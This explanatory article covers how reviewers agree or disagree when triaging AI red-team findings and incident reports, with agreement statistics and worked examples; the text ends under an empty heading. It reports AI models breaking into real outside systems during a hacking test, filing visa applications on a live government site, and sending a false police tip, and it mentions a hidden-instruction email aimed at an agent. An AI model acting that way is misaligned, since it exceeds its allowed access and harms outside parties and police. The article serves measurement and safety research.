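# Reviewer Agreement and Error in Triaging AI Red-Team Findings and Incident Reports

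## What reviewers decide when a finding or report arrives

AI developers, outside testers and members of the public regularly claim that an AI system has behaved badly. Some claims come from red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A red-team finding records one such test in which the system may have acted harmfully or insecurely. Other claims come from ordinary use. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted as it should not have.

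When a finding or report arrives, a reviewer, who may be a person or an AI model, decides whether the claim is real, what kind of problem it is, how serious it is, and who needs to hear about it. This first sort is called triage. The labels, counts, rates and severity ratings it produces form the safety record, which companies, researchers and governments then quote.

### Where the claims come from and who reads them

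A good red-team finding includes an input, the outputs it produced over repeated tries, and an argument about which rule those outputs break. In a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, participants tested a single language model against its model card, the document that sets out how the model and its guardrails should behave. Because a model's outputs vary at random, participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce bad outputs, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. Judges spent the whole weekend reading every submission by hand.

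Incident reports take many forms, including news stories, court filings, user complaints and company disclosures. The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database. Its founder, McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, dates the work to 2018 and says the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. The database distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, while an "incident ID" is the editors' short account of the event, with a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the developer, the deployer, the system and whoever was harmed. One incident can have several reports. The editors' manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), sets a presumption against including test failures and security demonstrations that harmed nobody, so most red-team findings stay with the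 developer and never reach the database.

Private groups run two collections similar to the AI Incident Database (AIID): the AIAAIC repository of AI incidents and controversies and the AI Vulnerability Database. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe all three as voluntary and crowdsourced. They invite submissions, filter them and publish the rest. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that crawls the news instead. AIID, AIAAIC and the monitor each use their own definitions and categories, and CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* warns that the conflicts between them make comparable research difficult. AIID also relies on press reports, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that this has drawn criticism that it teaches little about how a system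 came to fail.

Companies know more about their own failures than outsiders do, but they have a reason to keep quiet, because a written record of harm can surface in a lawsuit. McGregor observes that many firms collect user complaints and bug reports but don't call them incidents.

Some events never prompt a user complaint or news story and come to light only because a company searches its own logs. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found three incidents in which a model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations while attempting a simulated hacking exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

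Company staff, database editors and government officials all triage findings and reports, and increasingly AI models do too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which language models, not people, classify AIID's reports along five sets of categories. The OECD monitor publishes AI-generated reasons for calling a news story an incident.

### One invented report, step by step

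Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to handle repair requests. A tenant writes to the company that built the agent. She says she reported a smell of gas on Friday night, and the agent closed her request as a duplicate and told her she didn't need a visit. On Saturday a neighbour smelled gas too and rang the emergency line, and an engineer found a leaking pipe. Nobody was hurt. She attaches two screenshots. Two careful reviewers at the company, Ruth and Imran, read her message separately.

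**Is there enough evidence?** The screenshots show the agent's closing message but not the information it had when it closed the request. Ruth wants to see the logs before she goes further. Imran thinks the screenshots and the engineer's visit are enough. Running the agent again may not settle the question, because AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers a US government workshop, reports that this makes investigations harder. Imran's view fits AIID's practice, which is to ask for at least one source that supports the essential event and to record allegations without ruling on each factual claim. A developer that can read its own logs might reasonably ask for more evidence.

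**Is it valid?** AIID's editors check a submission for five things: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. Ruth and Imran disagree about the causal role. Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. Imran says the tenant would have waited anyway, because the association had no engineer on duty until Monday. Ruth says a human clerk would have told her to ring the emergency line.

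Whether the event was a near miss also depends on which definition the reviewer uses. AIID counts near harm when something independent of the system prevented the damage, as the neighbour did here. If the agent's own safety filter had caught the word "gas" and reopened the request, AIID would usually not count it. Wei and Heim define a near miss as any event that could have caused harm but did not, which would include both versions.

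**Is it a duplicate?** A month earlier, another tenant complained that the same agent had closed a request about a burst water pipe. This is a different event, but AIID has a category, the variant, for new events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Ruth sees two homes left unsafe by the same fault and files a variant. Imran thinks a flooded kitchen and a gas leak are different harms and opens a new incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a much larger case that raises the same problem, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can record one incident or one for each family, which changes the number of incidents in the database.

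**What type of problem is it?** *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides for the same government workshop, divides the field into security incidents, where the AI system is the target; misuse, where somebody intends the harm; and accidents, where nobody does. The gas case looks like an accident, but it would look like an attack if the logs contained a forwarded email with hidden instructions for the agent to close every open request.

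Since October 2026, reviewers have had another label to consider, "control incident". Voluntary guidance from three US agencies defines it as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The housing association had told its agent to close duplicates, so Imran thinks the agent followed an instruction badly. Ruth points out that the definition covers implicit policies as well as explicit ones, and that no landlord wants gas reports closed unread. Real cases can be easier to classify. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model asked to fill in a practice copy of a government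 form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. Hoefer thinks that looks a lot like a control incident.

**How severe is it?** Imran rates what happened, a frightened tenant and a repaired pipe, while Ruth rates the explosion that could have happened. Neither is careless, and reviewers will continue to differ in this way if the severity scale doesn't specify whether to rate actual or potential harm.

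**What should happen next?** A reviewer can dismiss the case, send it to engineers for a fix, escalate it to someone senior, notify people outside the company, or do several of these at once. Imran files a bug, while Ruth escalates the case and wants the association to check every request the agent has closed since the spring. The law sets thresholds for some notifications, but whether anyone looks them up often depends on the reviewer's severity rating.

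Disputes over these last two decisions have already become public. In July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a website, and the tip went to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in October. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the company said that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the police called the two-month delay unacceptable. The two sides hardly dispute the facts, but the company is rating the damage done and the police are rating how long it took to hear of it.

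Small differences at each step add up. If two reviewers agreed 90% of the time at each of the six decisions, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on the whole path for only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of reports. Real disagreements probably cluster in the hard cases, which would make the overall figure higher. But an early decision can also end the review and hide later disagreements. If Imran's answer on causation stands, the case is closed, and nobody learns that he and Ruth would have disagreed about severity.

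### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a real or serious case that triage dismisses or rates too low. A false alarm is a case that triage escalates or rates too high. Two rates describe how prone a reviewer is to each error. Sensitivity is the share of truly serious cases that the reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of non-serious cases that the reviewer leaves unflagged. The table uses an invented example of 1,000 reports, of which 50 are truly serious.

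| | Truly serious (50) | Not serious (950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer escalates** | 40 caught | 95 false alarms |
| **Reviewer does not escalate** | 10 misses | 855 correctly left alone |

This reviewer escalates 40 of the 50 serious cases, a sensitivity of 80%, and closes 855 of the 950 others, a specificity of 90%. Even at these rates, 95 of the 135 cases escalated to a senior colleague are false alarms, because serious cases are rare. The colleague will notice and may well ask for fewer escalations. The ten missed cases are among 865 closed files that nobody has a reason to reopen, so nobody complains that the reviewer escalates too few.

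### Why agreement is not accuracy

Organisations can seldom fill in that table because they do not know which cases were serious. They can give the same cases to two reviewers and see whether the labels match, which is a useful check of consistency but does not establish whether the labels are correct. Two reviewers who dismissed all 1,000 reports would agree every time and each be right 95% of the time, yet their sensitivity would be zero because they would miss every serious case. Kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, would not give this pair a high score, but it too compares reviewers only with each other.

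Anthropic's three break-ins show how a reasonable first label can fail. In July the company judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developers intend. The test environment had an internet connection it should not have had, and the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September Anthropic had rerun the models from points partway through the incidents, with altered evidence, and examined their internal activity, and it now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It conceded that what Claude said did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. A second reader in July who took the written reasoning at face value would have agreed with the first on a label that the company has since withdrawn. The September label may not be final either,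 since METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has yet to investigate.

More work could at least improve that label, but some questions may have no true answer. Logs could show whether the housing association's agent registered the word "gas", but not how severe a leak that hurt nobody was. CSET took a similar view after the DEF CON exercise, saying that deciding what counts as a "failure" or a "harm" is often deeply subjective.

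Some cases never reach a reviewer. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed Anthropic on whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, from January 2026. It was in a set of transcripts from tests with internet access that the July search had overlooked, so careful triage of the 141,006 runs could not have caught it.

### The pressure of volume

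After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would need about 77 working years, and the runs behind the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. How reassuring that is depends on how much one trusts the first scan and the automated reviewer.

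The public databases work on a smaller scale, with far fewer resources. AIID held 6,173 reports in May 2026, by McGregor's count. Anyone can submit a report, humans review it, and humans and machines classify it. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 108 new incidents for the three months to January. Atherton's next roundup has 109, and the one for May through July has 148, which took the numbering up to Incident 1618. Atherton warns against reading the clusters in the latest batch as a rise in harm, because many of the entries come from a deliberate search of the Kosovo press that included events from earlier years. The OECD monitor, which crawls the news automatically, listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026. The gap between 1,618 and 17,048 reflects what each project searches for and what it agrees to count, and is weak evidence of how much harm AI did.

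Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* republishes AIID's counts as a worldwide yearly series and cautions that the true figure is probably higher. Each point in a series like this depends on hundreds of decisions of the kind Ruth and Imran made about a gas leak. In most cases, one reviewer decided and nobody checked the decision, which leaves open how far anyone can trust the record.

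## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Statisticians have proposed many ways to measure agreement between two reviewers' independent labels, and these can give very different results. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a check in which two researchers judged whether 100 AI-written summaries of Reddit posts about AI harms were complete. They agreed on 93. Cohen's kappa, the most widely used statistic for agreement, was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gwet's AC1, a newer alternative, was 0.92 on the same labels.

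### A worked example

Suppose reviewers A and B separately decide which of 1,000 incident reports to flag as serious. Each flags 50, and 20 reports are on both lists.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **A does not flag** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of reports that got the same label from both reviewers: (20 + 920) / 1,000, or 94%.

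Now suppose B had picked 50 reports by drawing lots. A flagged 5% of everything, so about 5% of B's 50, or 2.5 reports, would match A's flags by luck. By the same reasoning both reviewers would leave about 902.5 reports alone. Chance agreement is therefore

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, or 90.5%.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to take this into account:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

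For A and B that gives (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. Their agreement could have exceeded chance by at most 9.5 percentage points, and it did so by 3.5. Kappa is negative when two reviewers agree less often than expected by chance.

A third calculation, positive agreement, ignores the reports that neither reviewer flagged. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by all the flags the two reviewers raised: 2 × 20 / (50 + 50), or 40%. In this example, B flagged 40% of the reports that A flagged. Negative agreement, the same calculation for unflagged reports, is 97%.

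The 94% looks good because serious reports are rare. Of the 940 agreements, 920 are reports that neither reviewer flagged, and most of those were probably easy. Even if A and B had flagged entirely different reports, they would have disagreed on only 100, so their raw agreement could not have been lower than 90%. The number of serious reports among the 920 can't be calculated from these figures and requires a different kind of estimate.

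Kappa is always lower than raw agreement unless agreement is perfect, and the gap can be wide even when neither label is very rare. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. Every judge's raw agreement exceeded its kappa by at least 33.8 points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51.

### Rare harm in prison medical records

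In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recruited GPs to read prisoners' medical records from 18 prisons and describe any avoidable harm they found. For part of the sample, two GPs independently reviewed the same records. In 92.9% of 3,447 cases, the two GPs agreed on whether avoidable harm was present, but kappa was 0.12.

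Those figures imply that chance agreement was about 92%, roughly one percentage point below the GPs' actual agreement. The GPs disagreed on about 245 cases. If they reported avoidable harm at similar rates, they both reported it in only twenty-odd cases, and when one GP reported it, there was about a one-in-six chance that the other had too.

McFadzean and colleagues take the low kappa as a sign that the GPs agreed with each other without necessarily detecting harm accurately. Kappa does not measure accuracy, but if each case has a right answer, one of the two GPs was wrong every time they disagreed, so they made at least 245 errors between them.

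The study team also compared its own judgments with the GPs' on 335 cases. Raw agreement was much lower than in the first comparison, at 69.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.37. The two labels were more evenly balanced in this group, which brought chance agreement down to about 51%. In many of the disagreements, the GPs proposed harm where the team saw substandard care that had hurt nobody.

### Is kappa too low when cases are rare?

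Many researchers think so. Kappa depends on how common the serious cases are as well as on how good the reviewers are, as the statistician Martin Bland shows with a simple model. If a share p of cases is serious and each reviewer is right with probability q, whatever the case, then

κ = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* (Bland) gives a formula for kappa that assumes reviewers make mistakes independently. Under this formula, two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.64 if half the reports are serious, 0.25 if 5% are, and 0.07 if 1% are, even though their accuracy is the same in each case.

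de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, argue that kappa answers the wrong question for a doctor with one patient to diagnose. The doctor wants to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis, and kappa instead relates agreement to how varied the whole sample is. In their illustration, two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 pairs of X-rays. Kappa is 0.45 if about 80% of the pairs show joint damage getting worse and 0.63 if about 37% do. They recommend positive and negative agreement instead.

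There is also experimental evidence against kappa. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked more than 300 people to judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which agreements were correct and could estimate how many came from lucky guesses. They grouped the judgments into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each and compared seven statistics with the true agreement. On average, kappa was more than 30 points too low and raw agreement was 13 points too high, while AC1 was closest to the true figure. In sessions with a 99-to-1 split between categories, kappa averaged 0.04 when the true figure was 0.56.

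I would not carry that result straight over to triage.

The experiment counted every correct agreement equally, and a session of 100 judgments with a 99-to-1 split contains about one rare case, so the raters' performance on rare cases barely affected the result, even though triage exists to find them. The low kappa of Bland's 90%-accurate reviewers also reflects a real problem for whoever has to act on their flags. When 5% of reports are serious, about two-thirds of the reports each reviewer flags are false alarms, and the other reviewer would flag only about 36% of the same reports.

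### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid low values when one label dominates. It uses kappa's formula but changes the chance agreement term to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the two reviewers flag. Gwet assumes that reviewers guess on only some cases, and that lopsided labels suggest they seldom guess. For A and B, π is 0.05, the chance term is 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.93.

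AC1 stays close to raw agreement. Its supporters count this as an advantage, but it isn't one if raw agreement is misleading. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, reports that pairs of raters agreed on one personality disorder at least 88% of the time. The lowest kappa was 0.565, and AC1 for the same ratings was 0.757. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two unrelated reviewers would be expected to *disagree*. With raw agreement held fixed, AC1 therefore rises as serious cases become rarer, while kappa falls. The table shows this for three invented pairs of reviewers.

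| Flags in 1,000 reports | Raw agreement | Positive agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each flags 50, 20 shared | 94% | 40% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Each flags 50, none shared | 90% | 0% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Each flags 500, 470 shared | 94% | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

AC1 is slightly higher for the pair who never flagged the same report than for the pair who agreed on 94% of their flags.

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports a case from AI red-teaming that is close to the middle row. Three AI judges decided whether a deliberately weak model had failed each test, and nearly every verdict was "fail". Two of the judges each passed 10% of the attempts and agreed on 80% of verdicts, which is possible only if they never passed the same attempt. Their kappa was −0.11, while AC1 would have been 0.76. The percentages fit a 30-attempt pilot better than the 45-attempt full study. In a sample that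 small, two judges who each passed three of the 30 attempts at random would have no passes in common about 72% of the time. Khandelwal reasonably treats the low kappa as a sign of skewed labels, not as proof that the judges' verdicts were unrelated.

AI researchers haven't settled on how to report agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its test sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus one, so it adds no information. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected statistics, which is a better approach.

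For a decision such as whether to escalate, positive agreement is the most useful single figure. It isn't corrected for chance, but this matters little when flags are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 5% of reports at random would have positive agreement of about 5%, compared with the 40% that A and B achieved. If each flagged half the reports at random, it would be about 50%, and kappa would be the better measure. AC1 is easier to defend when no label matters more than the others, as when reviewers sort reports by topic, but even then it should be reported with the raw counts.

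### Severity scales

Kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense for severity. A reviewer who rates the gas leak "high" when a colleague rates it "critical" has nearly agreed. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights the penalty is the number of steps between the two ratings. With quadratic weights it is that number squared, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.

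Suppose two pairs of reviewers rate the same 100 reports on a four-step scale from low to critical, and each reviewer uses each step 25 times. Each pair agrees exactly on 80 reports. The first pair's 20 disagreements are all one step apart. The second pair's are all between low and critical, perhaps because one reviewer rates actual harm and the other potential harm, as Imran and Ruth did. Ordinary kappa is 0.73 for both pairs. Linear weighted kappa is 0.84 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second, and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.92 for the first and 0.28 for the second. A team has to report which weights it used, and should choose them before it sees the results.

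Weighting does not solve the problem of skewed labels. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI-extracted legal reasoning, compares two sets of ratings of 28 legal issues. The ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all of them fell in one category. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, ratings of 324 answers to medical questions also never differed by more than one point, but exact agreement was 91.0% and weighted kappa was 0.83.

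How a team prepares its data before calculating agreement can matter as much as the weights it chooses. Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues compared staff incident reports with patient complaints at a London hospital in *Getting the whole story* (2021). They used AC1 for the type of problem and weighted kappa for the level of harm, and the weighted kappa for the patients' accounts was 0.63. For the harm ratings, they counted near misses as "no harm" and excluded reports with too little information to rate. Both choices are reasonable, but an AI triage team that made them would exclude from the calculation some of the cases on which Ruth and Imran are most likely to disagree.

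### Larger panels and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers who assign unordered categories. For each report, it takes the share of reviewer pairs who agree. If two of three reviewers flag a report, one of the three pairs agrees. It averages these shares over all reports and corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is estimated from how often the panel used each label. In one of Bland's examples, ten analysts classified 40 statements from family discussions as spoken in the role of adult, parent or child, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43.

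Fleiss' kappa suits a panel in which every report gets the same number of labels. In real triage teams, that number can vary because of holidays and shift changes, and volunteers may each label only a few reports. Krippendorff's alpha handles missing labels better because it uses whatever pairs of labels exist. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also penalize some disagreements more than others, so it works for severity scales as well as categories.

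Agreement between individual reviewers differs from the reliability of a panel's average. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how people grade AI answers, reports an alpha of 0.57 for one person's grade on a five-point scale. For the panel's average grade, it reports a reliability of 0.80 using a different measure, the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. If one person will triage each report, the single-reviewer figure is the relevant one.

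A poor choice of agreement statistic can change a conclusion. *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs*, on AI-written leaflets for patients, originally reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for three evaluators' quality scores. The published version replaces that figure with a single-evaluator intraclass correlation of 0.24.

### Reports with several tags

Reviewers can give one incident several tags. Suppose Ruth tags the gas leak "accident", "physical safety" and "control incident", while Imran tags it "accident", "physical safety" and "software fault". The Jaccard index divides the number of tags they share by the number of different tags they used between them, which gives two out of four, or 0.5. A team can average this over its reports, after deciding how to treat reports that neither reviewer tagged.

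The Jaccard index also works for sets of flagged reports. A and B flagged 80 different reports between them and shared 20, so their Jaccard index is 25%, while their positive agreement is 40%. Both figures describe the same overlap, so a reader who doesn't know which one a team used can easily make the wrong comparison.

The index doesn't correct for chance, so if nearly every report carries the tag "accident", that tag alone will raise the average. *Measuring agreement among several raters* presents a version of Fleiss' kappa that lets each reviewer choose more than one category. It recommends checking each category's contribution separately, because the total can hide a poor result for a rare tag. For triage, a simple table of positive agreement for each important tag serves much the same purpose.

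### A reviewer's consistency with themselves

The same statistics apply when one reviewer labels the same reports twice. Bland gives the results for 94 schoolchildren who answered a factual question about themselves, "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?", in a questionnaire and again in an interview. Eight changed their answer. Agreement was 91.5% and kappa was 0.80.

Human reviewers should do the second reading with the reports in a different order, and long enough after the first to have forgotten their labels. If Ruth often reverses her own decisions, there is little point in asking why she and Imran disagree until the team knows what she is unsure about.

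It is easy to run an automated reviewer on the same report repeatedly, but also easy to mistake consistent answers for correct ones. Rowe and colleagues set their model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero to make its answers reproducible. At that setting, a model may repeat the same mistake every time. A more demanding test would change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the evidence or the wording of the report, and check whether the label changes.

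### Confidence intervals and small samples

An agreement figure from a sample of reports is an estimate. Bland gives an approximate standard error for kappa:

standard error = √[raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / (n × (1 − chance agreement)²)]

For A and B's 1,000 reports, the standard error is about 0.079. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.21 to 0.52. With 100 reports in the same proportions, it would run from about −0.12 to 0.86, which would be too wide to show whether the reviewers agreed better than chance.

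The number of serious cases matters more than the total for estimating kappa precisely. Smits, Huibers and colleagues (2010), in *Patient safety in out-of-hours primary care*, had two reviewers check the same 50 Dutch medical records for potentially unsafe care. Agreement was 98.0% and kappa was 0.79, far better than in the English prisons, but the confidence interval for kappa ran from 0.39 to 1.00. These figures are consistent with both reviewers flagging the same two records and only one reviewer flagging a third. If they had also disagreed about one of the two records they both flagged, kappa would have dropped to about 0.48.

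Ten cases are too few to measure agreement reliably. If 5% of reports are serious, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing no serious reports. Even ten agreements out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 69%. When Rowe and colleagues tested how well their model had judged the severity that posters attached to a harm, the two researchers checked eight posts and disagreed about one. Kappa was 0.00 and AC1 was 0.86, but with only eight posts, neither figure is very reliable.

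A sample-size calculation helps only if it accounts for the cases that matter. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial joints, calculated that it needed 59 cases to test its kappa against a value of 0.50. In a triage queue where 5% of reports are serious, 59 randomly chosen reports would include about three serious ones.

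Bland's formula is unreliable when there are only a few disagreements, and larger panels need other methods. Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the variance formula commonly used for Fleiss' kappa is not valid for confidence intervals. A bootstrap is a practical alternative. A computer repeatedly draws reports from the sample with replacement, recalculates the statistic each time, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of results. No method, however, can make up for a sample with very few serious cases.

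### "Fair", "moderate" and "substantial"

Papers often describe kappa values in words. The usual scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, calls 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. Bland reproduces another scale, which calls the lowest band "poor", so the prison GPs' agreement was either "slight" or "poor" depending on the scale.

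On either scale, A and B have "fair" agreement, although each flagged 30 reports that the other did not. Whether this level of agreement is acceptable depends on what the team does with a report that only one reviewer flags. Escalating it takes some time, but closing it could leave a serious fault in place.

The labels are even more misleading when applied to AC1, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. In the personality disorder example, switching from kappa to AC1 changed the label for the same ratings from "moderate" to "substantial". Vach and Gerke say that nobody should apply the scale to AC1.

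A better threshold would start from the errors a team can tolerate. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) took 300 time measurements by expert evaluators and simulated 4,900 more evaluators with different amounts of error to see how much agreement each amount produced. A triage team could similarly simulate reviewers who miss 10%, 20% or 40% of serious reports. The simulation would have to include mistakes that reviewers share.

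### What a triage team should report

The full table of counts comes first, because readers can calculate raw agreement, positive agreement, kappa and AC1 from it. Each decision needs a separate table, since reviewers may agree on whether a report is valid but disagree about its severity. The counts should come from the labels reviewers gave before discussing the cases and include reports that any reviewer marked "can't tell".

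Readers also need to know how the team chose the reports. A team may sensibly add serious cases to a test set so that it has enough of them to study, but this raises kappa. Bland's 90%-accurate reviewers would have a kappa of 0.64 on a test set where half the reports were serious, but 0.25 on a queue where only 5% were.

For A and B, an adequate entry could be as short as this:

Two reviewers independently labelled all 1,000 reports in a random sample of those received in March. Both flagged 20 as serious, each flagged 30 that the other did not, and neither flagged the other 920. Positive agreement was 40% (95% confidence interval 29% to 52%), raw agreement was 94%, and kappa was 0.37 (0.21 to 0.52).

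## How well reviewers agree on red-team findings

Most published measurements of agreement on red-team findings concern whether an attempt to make a system misbehave succeeded or how serious the result is. There is much more evidence on success than on severity, and nearly all the evidence on severity comes from software security.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to measure agreement on how successful an attack was. Researchers at Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to get AI assistants to say harmful things, and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. After each conversation, the worker rated the attempt from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). The researchers later drew a random sample of 500 attempts against each of two models, and three other people rated each transcript on the same scale.

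Fleiss' kappa for the four raters was 0.32. This was low partly because Fleiss' kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure, kappa rose to 0.49. When they also excluded the attacker's own rating, it reached 0.55, the highest figure they found. Attackers apparently judged their own work differently from the other raters. This is awkward because the attackers' ratings were one of the study's two main measures of how vulnerable each model was to attack.

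A kappa of 0.49 means that raters often disagreed. Across the whole dataset, attackers reported success about 35% of the time. If each rater in the sample had reported success at that rate, two raters would have agreed on about 77% of transcripts, and when one reported a success, the other would have done so too about two-thirds of the time. Some requests also called for knowledge of weapons or chemistry, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the people judging the answers had it.

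### Eight judges on the same answers

Researchers now mostly use software to judge whether an attack succeeded. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the automated judge labels successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported this rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on the automated judge. Thirteen used human annotators.

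Wan and colleagues then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the dataset that the papers reused most, and applied two published attack methods to two of Meta's models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Eight judges labelled all 2,080 answers. The crudest judge looks for 37 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts any answer without one as a success. Meta's Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's Moderation tool are classifiers. The other four judges use OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a different prompt. Two prompts ask for a yes or no and two for a score, and one of each kind states criteria for harm.

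The paper's first author labelled the 1,040 answers from one attack method without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted 48 successes. The table compares each judge with those labels.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Misses (of 48) | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
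| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, score, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and all eight accepted ten, so they were unanimous on 89%. The refusals were easy to agree on, but the 112 answers that split the judges included 39 of the 48 successes, which are the answers a triage team would care about.

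OpenAI's Moderation tool, the worst of the eight, matched the human label on 92% of answers but caught only 13 of the 48 successes.

Llama Guard 3 missed only three of the 48 successes, so the 918 answers that every judge rejected can contain at most three. Someone who read just the 112 disputed answers and the ten that every judge accepted would have found at least 45. Sorting the answers this way required eight judges, though, and one annotator's standards determined what counted as a success.

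### Two judges, opposite rankings

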